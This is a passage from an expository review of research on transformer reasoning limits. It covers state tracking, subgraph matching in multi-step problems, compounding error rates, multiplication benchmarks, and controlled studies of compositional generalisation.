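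They then biased attention towards recent tokens, so that the network would rely on the current symbol and the last written state. With both changes, it stayed perfectly accurate on parity sequences with unusual proportions of ones, and on longer sequences in both tasks. The original failures therefore did not come from an inability to learn the step-by-step rule. This method is slower because the network needs a new pass for every state.

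States also have to be written out often enough for a transformer to learn to track them. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the shuffling of five objects into Python sessions that rearrange variables and sometimes print part of the result. Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, was fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands were simple swaps, the model's accuracy fell as the sessions printed results less often. When each command was an arbitrary rearrangement, the model failed to learn the task.

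A 280-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch also failed. With all five seeds, a version of DeltaNet, a recurrent design, learned the task and kept tracking the state in longer sessions. This agrees with an earlier experiment in which Liu and colleagues hid the correct answers at many training positions. Their transformers lost accuracy on S5, while the LSTM did not.

How far written reasoning extends also depends on the task. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a state in this way. At each step, attention has to find the last written state and the next move among all the others. The proof covers two kinds of task:

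- **Exactly one move leads from any state to any other.** On a ring of six places, for instance, only one rotation takes place 2 to place 5. The network learns to focus sharply on the relevant text, and training on short problems extends to much longer ones.
- **Many moves lead from one state to another.** With five cups, 24 of the 120 rearrangements take a ball from position 2 to position 5. Irrelevant moves then attract some of the attention, and the network generalises only to a fixed multiple of the training length.

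In the harder case, Huang and colleagues proved that the network can double the length it handles with each round of training on its own written solutions, up to the maximum in their model. Experiments with a six-place ring and with five objects matched these predictions.

The results for five objects matter because the network provably learns, through training, to use written steps, which overcome the limit on constant depth. But the proofs concern a simplified network without position information, so they don't guarantee that a large language model would learn the same procedure.

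### Taking the written steps away

Removing the written steps can bring the shortcut back. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out every state, then gradually deleted the states from the training examples. The tasks were counters that wrap around and rearrangements of three objects, over 15 to 25 moves. As the networks learned to work without more of the steps, their accuracy fell on sequences with unusual input totals, sometimes even when they still did well on ordinary sequences.

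The networks in the main comparison by Tsilivis and colleagues had four layers, too few to carry out 25 steps one layer at a time. With the number of parameters held fixed, wide networks learned to stop writing out the steps more reliably than deep ones. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that the written steps move into successive layers. The result fits a parallel shortcut better, though comparing designs cannot identify the procedure the networks learned.

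Learning the steps first can still help a network find a fast solution that is otherwise hard to find. The same study proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to compute the parity of a hidden subset of its inputs with written steps, and then learn to give the answer directly as the steps are removed. Finding that solution from the answers alone is computationally hard. However, the fast solution may be less robust than the slow one.

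### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) make a general prediction about regular languages for transformers that answer directly, in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. The prediction relies on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the totals. Earlier work showed that length generalisation is possible in theory for every task that C-RASP can express. Experiments suggest that transformers generally fail to generalise to longer inputs on other tasks.

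Yang and colleagues determined which regular languages C-RASP can express and gave an efficient method for checking whether a given language is one of them. C-RASP's basic component is a counter that can rise or fall without limit. It cannot express resettable memory or counters that wrap around. Without wrapping counters it cannot express parity, which is consistent with the failures on long sequences. Wrapping counters and resettable memory are the two Krohn-Rhodes components of solvable machines, so the existence of an exact constant-depth solution at each length is weak evidence that a trained network will handle longer inputs.

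Two very similar languages illustrate the difference. Strings in one are built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and strings in the other from "ab" and "aabb". When Yang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 150 letters, the results for the two languages differed sharply.

The reason is easier to see if each *a* is a step up and each *b* is a step down. In the first language, any trip below the starting level must go down exactly two steps and come straight back. So at every return to the start, the number of times a *b* has led to one step below the start must equal the number of arrivals two steps below it. Comparing these two totals at each return is enough to check the rule.

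In the second language, a trip upward may reach one step or two, but may reach the second step only once. The illegal block "aababb" reaches it twice. If an "ab" comes before this block, the totals are the same as for two legal copies of "aabb", so the error can't be detected from the totals.

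## Matching answers to training data: multi-step problems as computation graphs

Whereas tracking a state means applying one rule repeatedly, long multiplication and logic puzzles need several kinds of step, and one result can feed into several later ones. Dziri and colleagues tested large pretrained language models on problems like these in the first half of 2023. They concluded that the models mostly pieced answers together from fragments of computations in their training data, rather than working through the steps systematically. They call this subgraph matching. They had no access to the models' internal activations, so their evidence comes from comparing answers and written steps with the training data.

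### A graph for 7 × 49

In the computation graph for 7 × 49, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Long multiplication then adds six more nodes, each linked to the values that went into computing it:

| Layer | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 7 × 9 |
| 1 | 28 | 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 | the last digit of 63 |
| 2 | 6 | the carry from 63 |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 343 | 34 followed by 3 |

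A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input, and the graph's depth is its highest layer, which is 4 here. Width is meant to measure how many values a solver has to keep track of at once. Dziri and colleagues take each node's shortest distance from an input and find the most common distance. Strictly speaking, their formula gives that distance, but they want to measure the number of nodes at that distance. Here the width is three, because three nodes (3, 6 and 34) are two links from an input, which ties with the three inputs themselves at distance zero.

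A computation graph describes one algorithm, and the same question can often be answered by others. For example, calculating 7 × 49 as 7 × 50 minus 7 gives 343 with a much smaller graph than long multiplication. A deep graph therefore shows that long multiplication takes many steps in a row, but a model may have found another way.

### The three tasks

The first task was multiplication of numbers with up to five digits each.

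The second was a logic grid puzzle, in which the solver works out who lives in which house and what each person likes or owns. In one example with three houses in a row, Arnold lives in the third, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis fan and the soccer fan are neighbours. Eric can't live in the middle, because that would separate the tennis and soccer fans, so he must live in the first house. Each node after the clues is a partly filled grid, and each step fills in at least one more cell.

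The third task was a dynamic programming problem, which means that an algorithm can solve it by building up answers to smaller versions of the same problem. The solver has to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as high as possible, without choosing two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. The algorithm starts at the right-hand end and computes

dp_i = max(dp_{i+1}, a_i + dp_{i+2}, 0)

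Here a_i is the number at position *i*, and dp_i is the best sum from that position onwards. At each position, the algorithm either skips the number or takes it and skips the next one. From right to left, the best sums are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and a second pass finds which numbers to choose.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

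### Inside and outside the trained sizes

The models might simply have lacked practice, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, separately on each task:

| Task | Training examples | Largest problems in training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | about 1.8 million | 3 by 3 and 4 by 2 digits |
| Dynamic programming | about 142,000 | lists of five numbers |
| Logic puzzles | about 41,000 | four houses with four attributes |

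The training data for the first two tasks included most of the possible problems at the sizes used. For example, there are 177,155 lists of one to five whole numbers between −5 and 5, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 80% of them. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same happened when the researchers divided the problems by depth or width.

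They then trained GPT-3 to write out every step of the algorithm. For multiplication, they stopped at 3-digit by 2-digit problems because longer examples cost much more. The model was again almost perfect on the trained sizes and failed on larger problems. Further training did not help, even in one run that went through the multiplication data 60 times and cost $50,000.

The held-out scores rule out plain memorisation of whole problems. Subgraph matching predicts the collapse, but the network's lack of training on numbers that long could also explain it. Liu and colleagues' parity networks also failed on longer inputs, partly because some positions were new to them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the problem size fixed and remove particular fragments from the training data. Chang and colleagues' controlled tasks, built around a formal definition of pattern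 matching, come closer to doing that.

One side experiment doesn't fit subgraph matching very well. To check whether GPT-3's errors came from how it splits numbers into tokens, the researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2-XL, from scratch with one token per digit. Its 90 million training examples covered multiplications up to 4 by 4 digits, yet it failed on 3-by-3 test problems. The fragments it needed must have been very common in that data, so either GPT-2-XL did not learn to match them or matching them was not enough.

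### When a fragment counts as seen

The most direct evidence for subgraph matching comes from the steps the models wrote. Dziri and colleagues define a node's *full computation* as the node and everything that leads to it. In the graph for 7 × 49, the full computation of 63 contains only 7, 9 and 63. The full computation of 34 contains all three inputs, both products and the carry.

A full computation counts as seen if an identical one occurs anywhere in a training example's graph. For example, the computation of the 34 in 7 × 49 counts as seen if the training data includes 7 × 249, because solving that problem also involves multiplying 7 × 9, carrying the 6 and adding it to 7 × 4. All of 7 × 49 also occurs in 49 × 57, as the first line of the working.

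For multiplication and dynamic programming, the full computations behind right answers appeared significantly more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. In both groups, the frequencies fell towards zero for deep computations because no test problem was in the training set. Dziri and colleagues take the difference between the groups as a sign that pattern matching produced the right answers.

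This is only a correlation, and the way it was measured probably accounts for part of it. The researchers searched the training examples for the graph that the model wrote, including its mistakes. Those examples contain only correct working, so a step such as 7 × 9 = 53, or any later value that depends on it, is unlikely to match anything in them. Wrong answers usually contain wrong steps, so even a model that carried out long multiplication properly but made occasional mistakes would show fewer matches for its wrong answers.

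The near-complete training data makes this worry more serious. There, 7 × 9 occurs about as often as 3 × 2, and correct fragments of the same size should generally have similar frequencies. Familiar fragments should therefore differ from unfamiliar ones mainly in size. Small subproblems are both more common and easier than large ones. For example, a particular two-digit by one-digit product occurs inside larger problems roughly ten times as often as a particular three-digit by one-digit product. Comparing fragments of equal depth removes some, but not necessarily all, of this effect.

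A fairer test would be to look up the correct graph for each problem, regardless of what the model wrote. It would be even better to remove some fragments from the training data and retrain the model.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the nodes in the written steps into four categories. Suppose a model working on 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 53. This is a *local error*, an incorrect computation from correct inputs. The model then carries 5 instead of 6 and adds it to 28 to get 33. These are *propagation errors*, because each computation is correct but starts from an incorrect value. If the model nevertheless answers 343, the answer is a *restoration error*, a correct value that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The product 7 × 4 = 28 is *fully correct*, because both its inputs and its computation are correct.

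Nearly all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers conclude that the models could do single steps, perhaps from memory, but could not combine them.

Propagation errors can also be evidence against that conclusion. A model that carries the wrong 5 forward and correctly gets 33 has used its own earlier result, as it would when following a procedure. One early error can make many later nodes wrong, so a model that mostly follows the procedure but makes some mistakes would produce a high ratio of propagation errors.

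Restoration errors are better evidence that the model used something other than the written procedure, and they were common in the puzzles and the dynamic programming task. They were rare in multiplication, but there is similar evidence there. Among the correct answers to 4-by-2-digit problems, a size that the step-by-step training left out, 82.3% had at least one error in the written steps. The written steps therefore can't fully and accurately describe how the model reached most of these answers.

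However, the 82.3% covers only correct answers, and there were probably few of them, since this model did so badly outside its trained sizes. The researchers also counted any value missing from the reference graph as wrong, so a valid calculation that took different steps would look like an error. They suggest that the model remembered the products from pretraining. It may have remembered some, but there are 810,000 products of this size, and few can be common in ordinary text.

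### Digits that are easy to guess

A model can get part of an answer right without doing the whole calculation. To predict which parts, Dziri and colleagues use relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of an output digit *Y*, a measure of how uncertain it is before one looks at the inputs. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the input digits *X*. A score of 0 means that those digits don't help at all, and a score of 1 means that they settle the matter. These are scores for multiplying two three-digit numbers, where the product has six digits if one allows a leading zero:

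| Digit of the product | Known input digits | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | both last digits | 1.000 |
| Last | one last digit | 0.223 |
| First | both first digits | 0.792 |
| Second | both first digits | 0.088 |
| Second to last | both last digits | 0.101 |

The first and last digits of the product are therefore easy to predict from two input digits, but the digits next to them are much harder. As predicted, models often got the first and last digits right even when the whole answer was wrong. In the dynamic programming task, models were most often right about whether to take the first number, and that choice also had the highest score.

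A correct last digit is weak evidence of which procedure a model used. In 7 × 49, for example, a shortcut and ordinary long multiplication can both get the last digit from 7 × 9. A correct first digit is more informative when the middle digits are wrong. Long multiplication produces the first digit at the end, after all the carries, so a model that makes this kind of error has probably estimated the size of the product.

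Later results fit the predictions less neatly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2024 in which models failed to find the last digit of a product but succeeded with the first. Based on relative information gain, one would expect the reverse. The measure captures how much a few input digits reveal about the output, which doesn't necessarily match how easily a model learns the rule connecting them.

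### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that transformers will fail on large enough problems. Suppose that a solution needs *n* independent steps, each with probability ε of going wrong, and that the model combines the results perfectly. All the steps come out right with probability (1 − ε)^n. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Wrong intermediate results can occasionally combine into the right answer by luck. If the chance of this is below c_n, then

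P(right answer) < c_n + (1 − ε)^n (1 − c_n)

Multiplication fits this description, since the solver multiplies the first number by each digit of the second separately and then adds up the results.

Other tasks apply the same step repeatedly to its own output. Let s_n be the probability of being right after *n* steps, and let *c* be the highest chance that a step starting from a wrong value lands on the right one. To be right after step *n*, the model must either have been right before and made no error, or have been wrong before and recovered:

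s_n ≤ (1 − ε) s_{n−1} + c (1 − s_{n−1})

As *n* grows, this upper limit approaches c / (c + ε), the value that one more step leaves unchanged. With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, that value is 0.001 / 0.011, or about 9%. In their informal statements of both results, Dziri and colleagues mistakenly write that the probability of a wrong answer decreases exponentially. The formulas show that the probability of a correct answer decreases.

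The limit depends enormously on the two rates:

| Error per step | Recovery per step | Highest success, 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01% | none | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Dziri and colleagues note that the mathematics applies to any good but imperfect estimator, not just transformers. We also can't use it to determine which procedure a model uses, because a model that matches patterns and one that follows the textbook method carelessly would face the same limit if they had the same error rates.

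The conclusion therefore depends on whether the error rate stays fixed and recovery stays rare. The researchers expect little recovery because, if a step has many possible outputs and errors are spread evenly over them, a wrong value will seldom lead back to the right one by accident. This seems right for a solver that never rechecks earlier steps, but one that does can also recover by finding and correcting its errors.

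### Do errors really behave like this?

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy dropped as the numbers got longer for every model except one that could run code. Many errors were "close carry" errors, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. These errors looked largely independent, so if *p* is the chance of an error at a column that adds up to 9 or 10, the model gets a sum with *n* such columns right about (1 − p)^n of the time.

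The wrong digits are also evidence about the procedure. Another common mistake was to shift one number a few places before adding. Together, the two kinds of error account for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 62.9% of those from GPT-5. As with Brown and VanLehn's pupils, an answer that is the exact sum of two misaligned numbers is more informative than an arbitrary wrong answer. It looks like column addition with the columns misaligned, though other procedures could make the same mistake.

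The error rate does not always stay fixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier output. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the model became on later turns, whereas independent errors would not have affected later accuracy. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable however many mistakes came before.

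*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to a uniform error rate for a different reason. It proposes that most tokens in a long text are nearly certain given the context, and that serious errors occur at a small number of key tokens. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, the probability of success falls much more slowly than (1 − ε)^n. This is a proposed model, and long calculations may have a higher share of key tokens than ordinary prose.

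Recovery can also be as rare as Dziri and colleagues assumed. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) finds that accuracy differs by about 43% between arithmetic procedures of 5 and 95 steps, averaged across models. After a wrong first answer, models almost never gave the right one later in the same output. However, a model that corrects a mistake before giving its first answer is counted as right the first time, so these figures don't measure the kind of recovery that matters most for long reasoning.

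### Multiplication without tools, 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on complex compositional tasks "out-of-the-box", and that having the models write out the steps could not fix this. Newer multiplication scores support part of this claim and contradict the rest.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested models far stronger than GPT-3 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that wrote little or no reasoning did very badly on multiplication, and none scored above 60% on a measure of the share of digits that are correct before the first error. Scores improved only when models could reason at length. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tools, so they treat the scores as upper bounds.

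Models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for each of these calculations. If one token in 1,000 contained an error that ruined the answer, a 5,000-token calculation would succeed less than 1% of the time. A model that usually gets such calculations right must either make errors extremely rarely or correct most of them.

*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested 67 models on seven multiplications, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but the answer key was wrong then because of a rounding error, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. People also like to post products like that one online, so models may have seen the answer in training.

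*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, also from 2026, reports worse results. It defines a problem's arithmetic load as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. Accuracy fell sharply as the load grew and was often close to zero above 100. If the digits of both numbers are counted, multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros has a load of 100.

The training method matters too. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the failure of ordinary fine-tuning to the network not learning long-range dependencies between digits. According to UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with two to 12 layers all scored below 1% on products of two four-digit numbers. The University of Chicago also reports that one addition to the training raised a two-layer model's score to 99%, without any written steps. At least at this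 size, then, a transformer can compute the products, but ordinary fine-tuning failed to teach it how.

### Open problems in mathematics

More recent AI results in mathematics are a harder test of the 2023 claim than multiplication. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The other gives a linear programming method whose number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

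A proof like this is a deep computation graph in which a single wrong step can invalidate everything after it. At an uncorrected error rate of 1% per step, a 1,000-step argument would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Any limits on these systems are far beyond those the 2023 experiments suggested.

Errors still occur. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, an example of a local mistake that propagates. None of the three came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. About 45% of the 722 papers included some Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

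This kind of checking changes the recovery rate in the formulas. Anthropic used AI to produce 13 million lines of Lean code that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Xena post reports compiling it. Even one faulty line in a million would have left about 13 errors, and Lean would have rejected the proof. But a system that can run the checker, read the error message and try again doesn't need such a low error rate. GPT-3's training examples, by contrast, showed only flawless working, so it had no chance to learn to notice a mistake and go back. Dziri and colleagues recommended adding planning modules and methods that repeatedly refine an answer.

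### What a correct proof reveals about the procedure

A model can't copy the whole solution to an open problem from its training data, because it isn't there. But a new proof, whether by a human or a model, can still consist largely of standard lemmas and tricks in a new arrangement. If subgraph matching includes assembling known pieces into any new structure that works, it is hard to distinguish from competent mathematics. The new results make a narrower version implausible as a general account of these systems, namely that a model can succeed only when large parts of the solution have already occurred in training. The results don't show how a model finds the pieces or decides which ones fit.

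A valid proof also doesn't show that the model reached its conclusion by the steps it wrote. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so the proof is correct however the model came up with it. The 4-by-2-digit multiplications had correct answers below faulty working, but there too the written text is separate from the computation that produced it.

Long reasoning also makes the original matching method harder to apply. In sanand0's test, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make a multiplication easier. The graph for long multiplication doesn't contain this step, so comparing the model's work with that graph would count a sensible step as an error.

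## Controlled tasks: how far pattern matching can reach

To study pattern matching by itself, researchers need tasks that can't be solved any other way. A network that gets 49 × 7 right without having seen it in training may have pieced the answer together from familiar fragments, as Dziri and colleagues suspected GPT-3 of doing. But it may also have learned that order doesn't matter in multiplication and recalled 7 × 49, or learned one way of multiplying digits and used it on each digit in turn. Similarly, in a puzzle, it could learn a rule about neighbouring houses and apply it to any two houses.

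Chang and colleagues built such tasks. They first circulated the work in May 2025 as *The Coverage Principle* (2025) and published a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026. They distinguish three routes to a right answer on a new problem:

- Pattern matching swaps input fragments that behaved alike in training.
- Property-based generalisation relies on something that is true of an operation for all inputs, for example that order doesn't matter or that one input never affects the result.
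- Shared-operator generalisation uses the same operation at several points in a computation, so whatever the network learns about it at one point also helps at the others.

They call this list preliminary. Most real tasks allow all three routes, but their experiments use random lookup tables, with a separate table for each step, so only pattern matching is possible.

### Swaps that a hidden value allows

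In the simplest task, the input is three tokens and the answer is one:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The table f₁ turns the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and f₂ combines that value with the third token. Training examples show the input and the answer but never the intermediate value.

Suppose f₁ gives the same hidden value for AB, CD and HJ, and the training data includes these answers:

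| First two tokens | Third token E | Third token F | Third token G |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | P | Q | not shown |
| CD | P | not shown | R |
| HJ | not shown | not shown | R |

If a learner has seen that ABF has the answer Q, and that ABE and CDE have the same answer as each other, it can treat AB and CD as interchangeable and answer Q to CDF. If CDG and HJG also share an answer, the learner can answer Q to HJF by replacing HJ with CD and then CD with AB, even though AB and HJ never appeared with the same third token.

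The general definition covers fragments at any set of positions *I*. Two fragments are *functionally k-equivalent* at *I* in a training set if they meet two conditions:

1. The set contains at least *k* pairs of inputs that have one fragment or the other at *I* and are identical everywhere else.
2. In every such pair, the two inputs have the same answer.

The *substitution graph* has a node for every possible input and a link between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of functionally k-equivalent fragments. An input is in the *k-coverage* of the training set if a chain of links connects it to a training example. HJF is in the 1-coverage of the table above but not in its 2-coverage, because no two rows share more than one third token. Since coverage depends only on the data, researchers can compute before training a model which questions pattern matching could answer.

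### Accuracy and the number of shared contexts

The main experiment used 50 tokens, which gives each table 2,500 entries. Chang and colleagues held out 30% of each table's entries and drew 10,000 training examples from the roughly 61,000 inputs that depend only on the remaining entries. They trained GPT-2 networks with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, as well as a small Mamba, which carries a running state instead of using attention.

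On questions that required a missing table entry, GPT-2's accuracy stayed at chance, one in 50, however long it trained. The entries are random, so no learner could work out a missing one. The result is therefore more a check on the design than a finding about transformers. It confirms that the model had no other way to find the answers to these questions.

The more informative questions combined familiar entries in new ways. All of them were already in the 1-coverage with 5,000 training examples. But when GPT-2 was trained on 10,000 examples, its accuracy still depended heavily on how many shared contexts supported the necessary swaps. It learned well-supported questions quickly but lagged on weakly supported ones even after tens of thousands of passes through the data.

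A single shared context is poor evidence that two fragments have the same hidden value. Fragments with different hidden values agree by chance in about one context in 50, and a fragment has far more of these than fragments that share its value. A rough calculation from the design suggests that if one agreement is enough, a typical fragment is matched with about 21 fragments that share its hidden value and 12 that don't. Requiring two agreements leaves about eight correct matches and fewer than 0.1 false ones. Even an ideal learner should therefore hesitate to swap fragments after one agreement, so GPT-2's slowness on these questions isn't necessarily a flaw.

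### How fast the data requirement grows

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data pattern matching needs on the two-step task. The proof concerns an idealised learner that generalises exactly within the k-coverage. For a large number of tokens *n*, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it can answer every new combination of familiar entries if the number of training examples *N* is about

N = n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

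The exponent comes from asking when every fragment has a partner:

1. There are about n³ possible inputs, so each one is in the training set with probability p = N/n³.
2. Two fragments both appear with a given third token with probability p². There are *n* third tokens, so the chance of at least *k* shared contexts is roughly (np²)^k when p is small.
3. There are n² fragments and *n* hidden values, so about *n* fragments have the same hidden value.
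4. For chains of swaps to connect them all, each needs at least one partner, so n(np²)^k must be at least about 1.
5. Solving for p gives n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives N.

The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. For *k* ≥ 2, the researchers proved that the learner fails on some two-step tasks if it has less data than this exponent implies.

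To test the prediction, they varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200 and looked for the smallest training set that let a network reach 99% on new combinations soon after it had fitted the training data. They estimated the exponent for the two-step task and two longer ones:

| GPT-2 parameters | Two steps | Two separate lookups, then a third that combines them | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
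| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

With an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. The 96-million-parameter network, trained with 50 tokens, went abruptly from failure to success at about 20,000 examples, a third of the available combinations.

The two-step exponents all fall between 2 and 2.5, as the theory predicts, and so does Mamba's. Making GPT-2 about 20 times larger barely changed them. Falling in that range is a fairly easy test to pass, though, because the range allows for any value of *k*. The measurements are also imprecise, since the researchers knew only that 75% of each measured requirement was too little. Over a fourfold range of token counts, that uncertainty could shift an exponent by about 0.2, which is too much to tell which *k* describes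 the network.

### Clusters that stand for the hidden value

Chang and colleagues found that, inside GPT-2, the vectors of fragments with the same hidden value were more similar to one another than to those of other fragments. These clusters were clearest at the second token in the lower layers. They were tighter for questions with more shared contexts and absent for questions outside the coverage. When the researchers replaced the vector at the second token in the lower layers with one from an input with a different hidden value, the network's answer moved towards the answer for that input.

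This makes the usual contrast between pattern matching and real computation less clear. A network that puts AB, CD and HJ in one cluster, then looks up the answer from the cluster and the third token, is computing f₁ followed by f₂, which is the correct procedure for random tables. Pattern matching in this sense limits what a network can learn from its data, but the network can still compute the intermediate value.

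A transformer can also represent the result of the first step in a form that standard tools don't detect. The logit lens, which reads an internal vector as if it were the network's final output, did not reveal this hidden value at first. It did after the researchers used the same table for both steps and added every first-step result to the training data, which tied each hidden value to a token.

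### When one input affects the answer twice

In another task, the second token matters at both steps:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃)

AB and CD may still have the same hidden value, but swapping them also changes B to D, which the second step uses directly. So two fragments are safe to swap only if they also have the same second token. Chang and colleagues call this *path ambiguity*. It removes most of the evidence for safe swaps. With 50 tokens, each fragment shares its hidden value with about 35 of the fragments used in training, but shares both its hidden value and its second token with an average of about 0.7.

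GPT-2 failed to generalise fully here even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available combinations. The 1.5-billion-parameter version was no better, and Mamba failed similarly. After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96%, but its vectors clustered by the combination of hidden value and second token rather than by hidden value alone.

The researchers describe this as a structural barrier. It does limit what swaps can achieve, but GPT-2's separate clusters were a sensible response to the task. Because f₂ is random, its output for B doesn't help predict its output for D. The model therefore can't learn from the data that AB and CD have the same hidden value, and knowing it wouldn't help. A second step with some regularity would better test whether networks can form one representation of a value and use it in several contexts.

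Chain of thought helps much more with longer chains than with path ambiguity. When networks wrote out each intermediate value, the exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent. On the path-ambiguity task, writing out the hidden value improved accuracy but left it below the 100% that the ordinary two-step task reached under the same conditions. The second lookup in the path-ambiguity task still depends on three values, so f₂ has 125,000 entries instead of 2,500, and each entry appears far less often in training.

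Chang and colleagues also found that the vectors at the written value still varied with the second token, and took this as a sign that the network had not separated the two. But the network predicts its answer from that position, so information about the second token has to reach it at some point.

### New combinations of known operations

When operations aren't random tables, a new combination of them can give the same results as one seen in training. For example, taking a string's most common letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting and then taking the most common letter. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* measures how much such equivalences help small transformers that answer directly, without writing out the steps. They scored 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when every test sequence had one. The study counted two sequences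 as equivalent if they agreed on even 1% of inputs, so loose resemblances matter too. On random one-to-one tables, where no two sequences were equivalent, transformers that answered directly were never right, while those that wrote out the steps remained nearly perfect.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, reports success on combinations and rules that were missing from training. One experiment used seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. Five of them (XOR, OR, AND, NOR and NAND) combine the binary digits of two numbers place by place, and two shift the digits of the first number by one place. The network received numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that

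(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d

The model had to work out both operations, then apply them to *a*, *b* and a new number *u*, writing the intermediate result along the way. Gray trained on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operations, tested on the missing one, and repeated this for every pair.

Accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, compared with 88–94% on familiar pairs. Two standard methods, nearest neighbours and a small non-transformer network, scored 0% on every missing pair. Without writing out the intermediate result, accuracy on the best pair, XOR followed by OR, fell from 73.2% to 29.1%.

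Formal coverage doesn't quite apply to this task, because some inputs fit several pairs of operations and so have no single right answer. Swaps of whole numbers probably couldn't reach most test questions anyway, because each pair allows about 16.8 million choices of *a*, *b*, *c* and *u*, and the training data had only about 3,000 examples of each familiar pair.

But the network didn't need to discover a new operation, since it had seen all seven in both positions. Another of Gray's baselines estimated a table for each operation from the familiar pairs and then tried every combination. It scored at least 99% on all seven missing pairs for which Gray lists results, so the familiar pairs contained nearly all the information needed. The network could also exploit properties of the operations. For example, XOR applies the same rule to each bit, and a shift ignores the second number. Gray attributes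 the high score on XOR followed by OR to algebraic constraints that it shares with many familiar pairs. The transformer therefore most likely used the property-based and shared-operator routes. Chang and colleagues had deliberately blocked both, so the two studies don't conflict.

### A missing entry in a rule

Gray's other experiment comes closer to testing a network on a rule it has never seen. A row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. In the main version, a cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, meaning 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the network's predictions wherever that pattern occurred. In 47 of 60 runs with longer training, a two-layer transformer recovered the entry, defined as reaching at least 70% accuracy on the hidden pattern.

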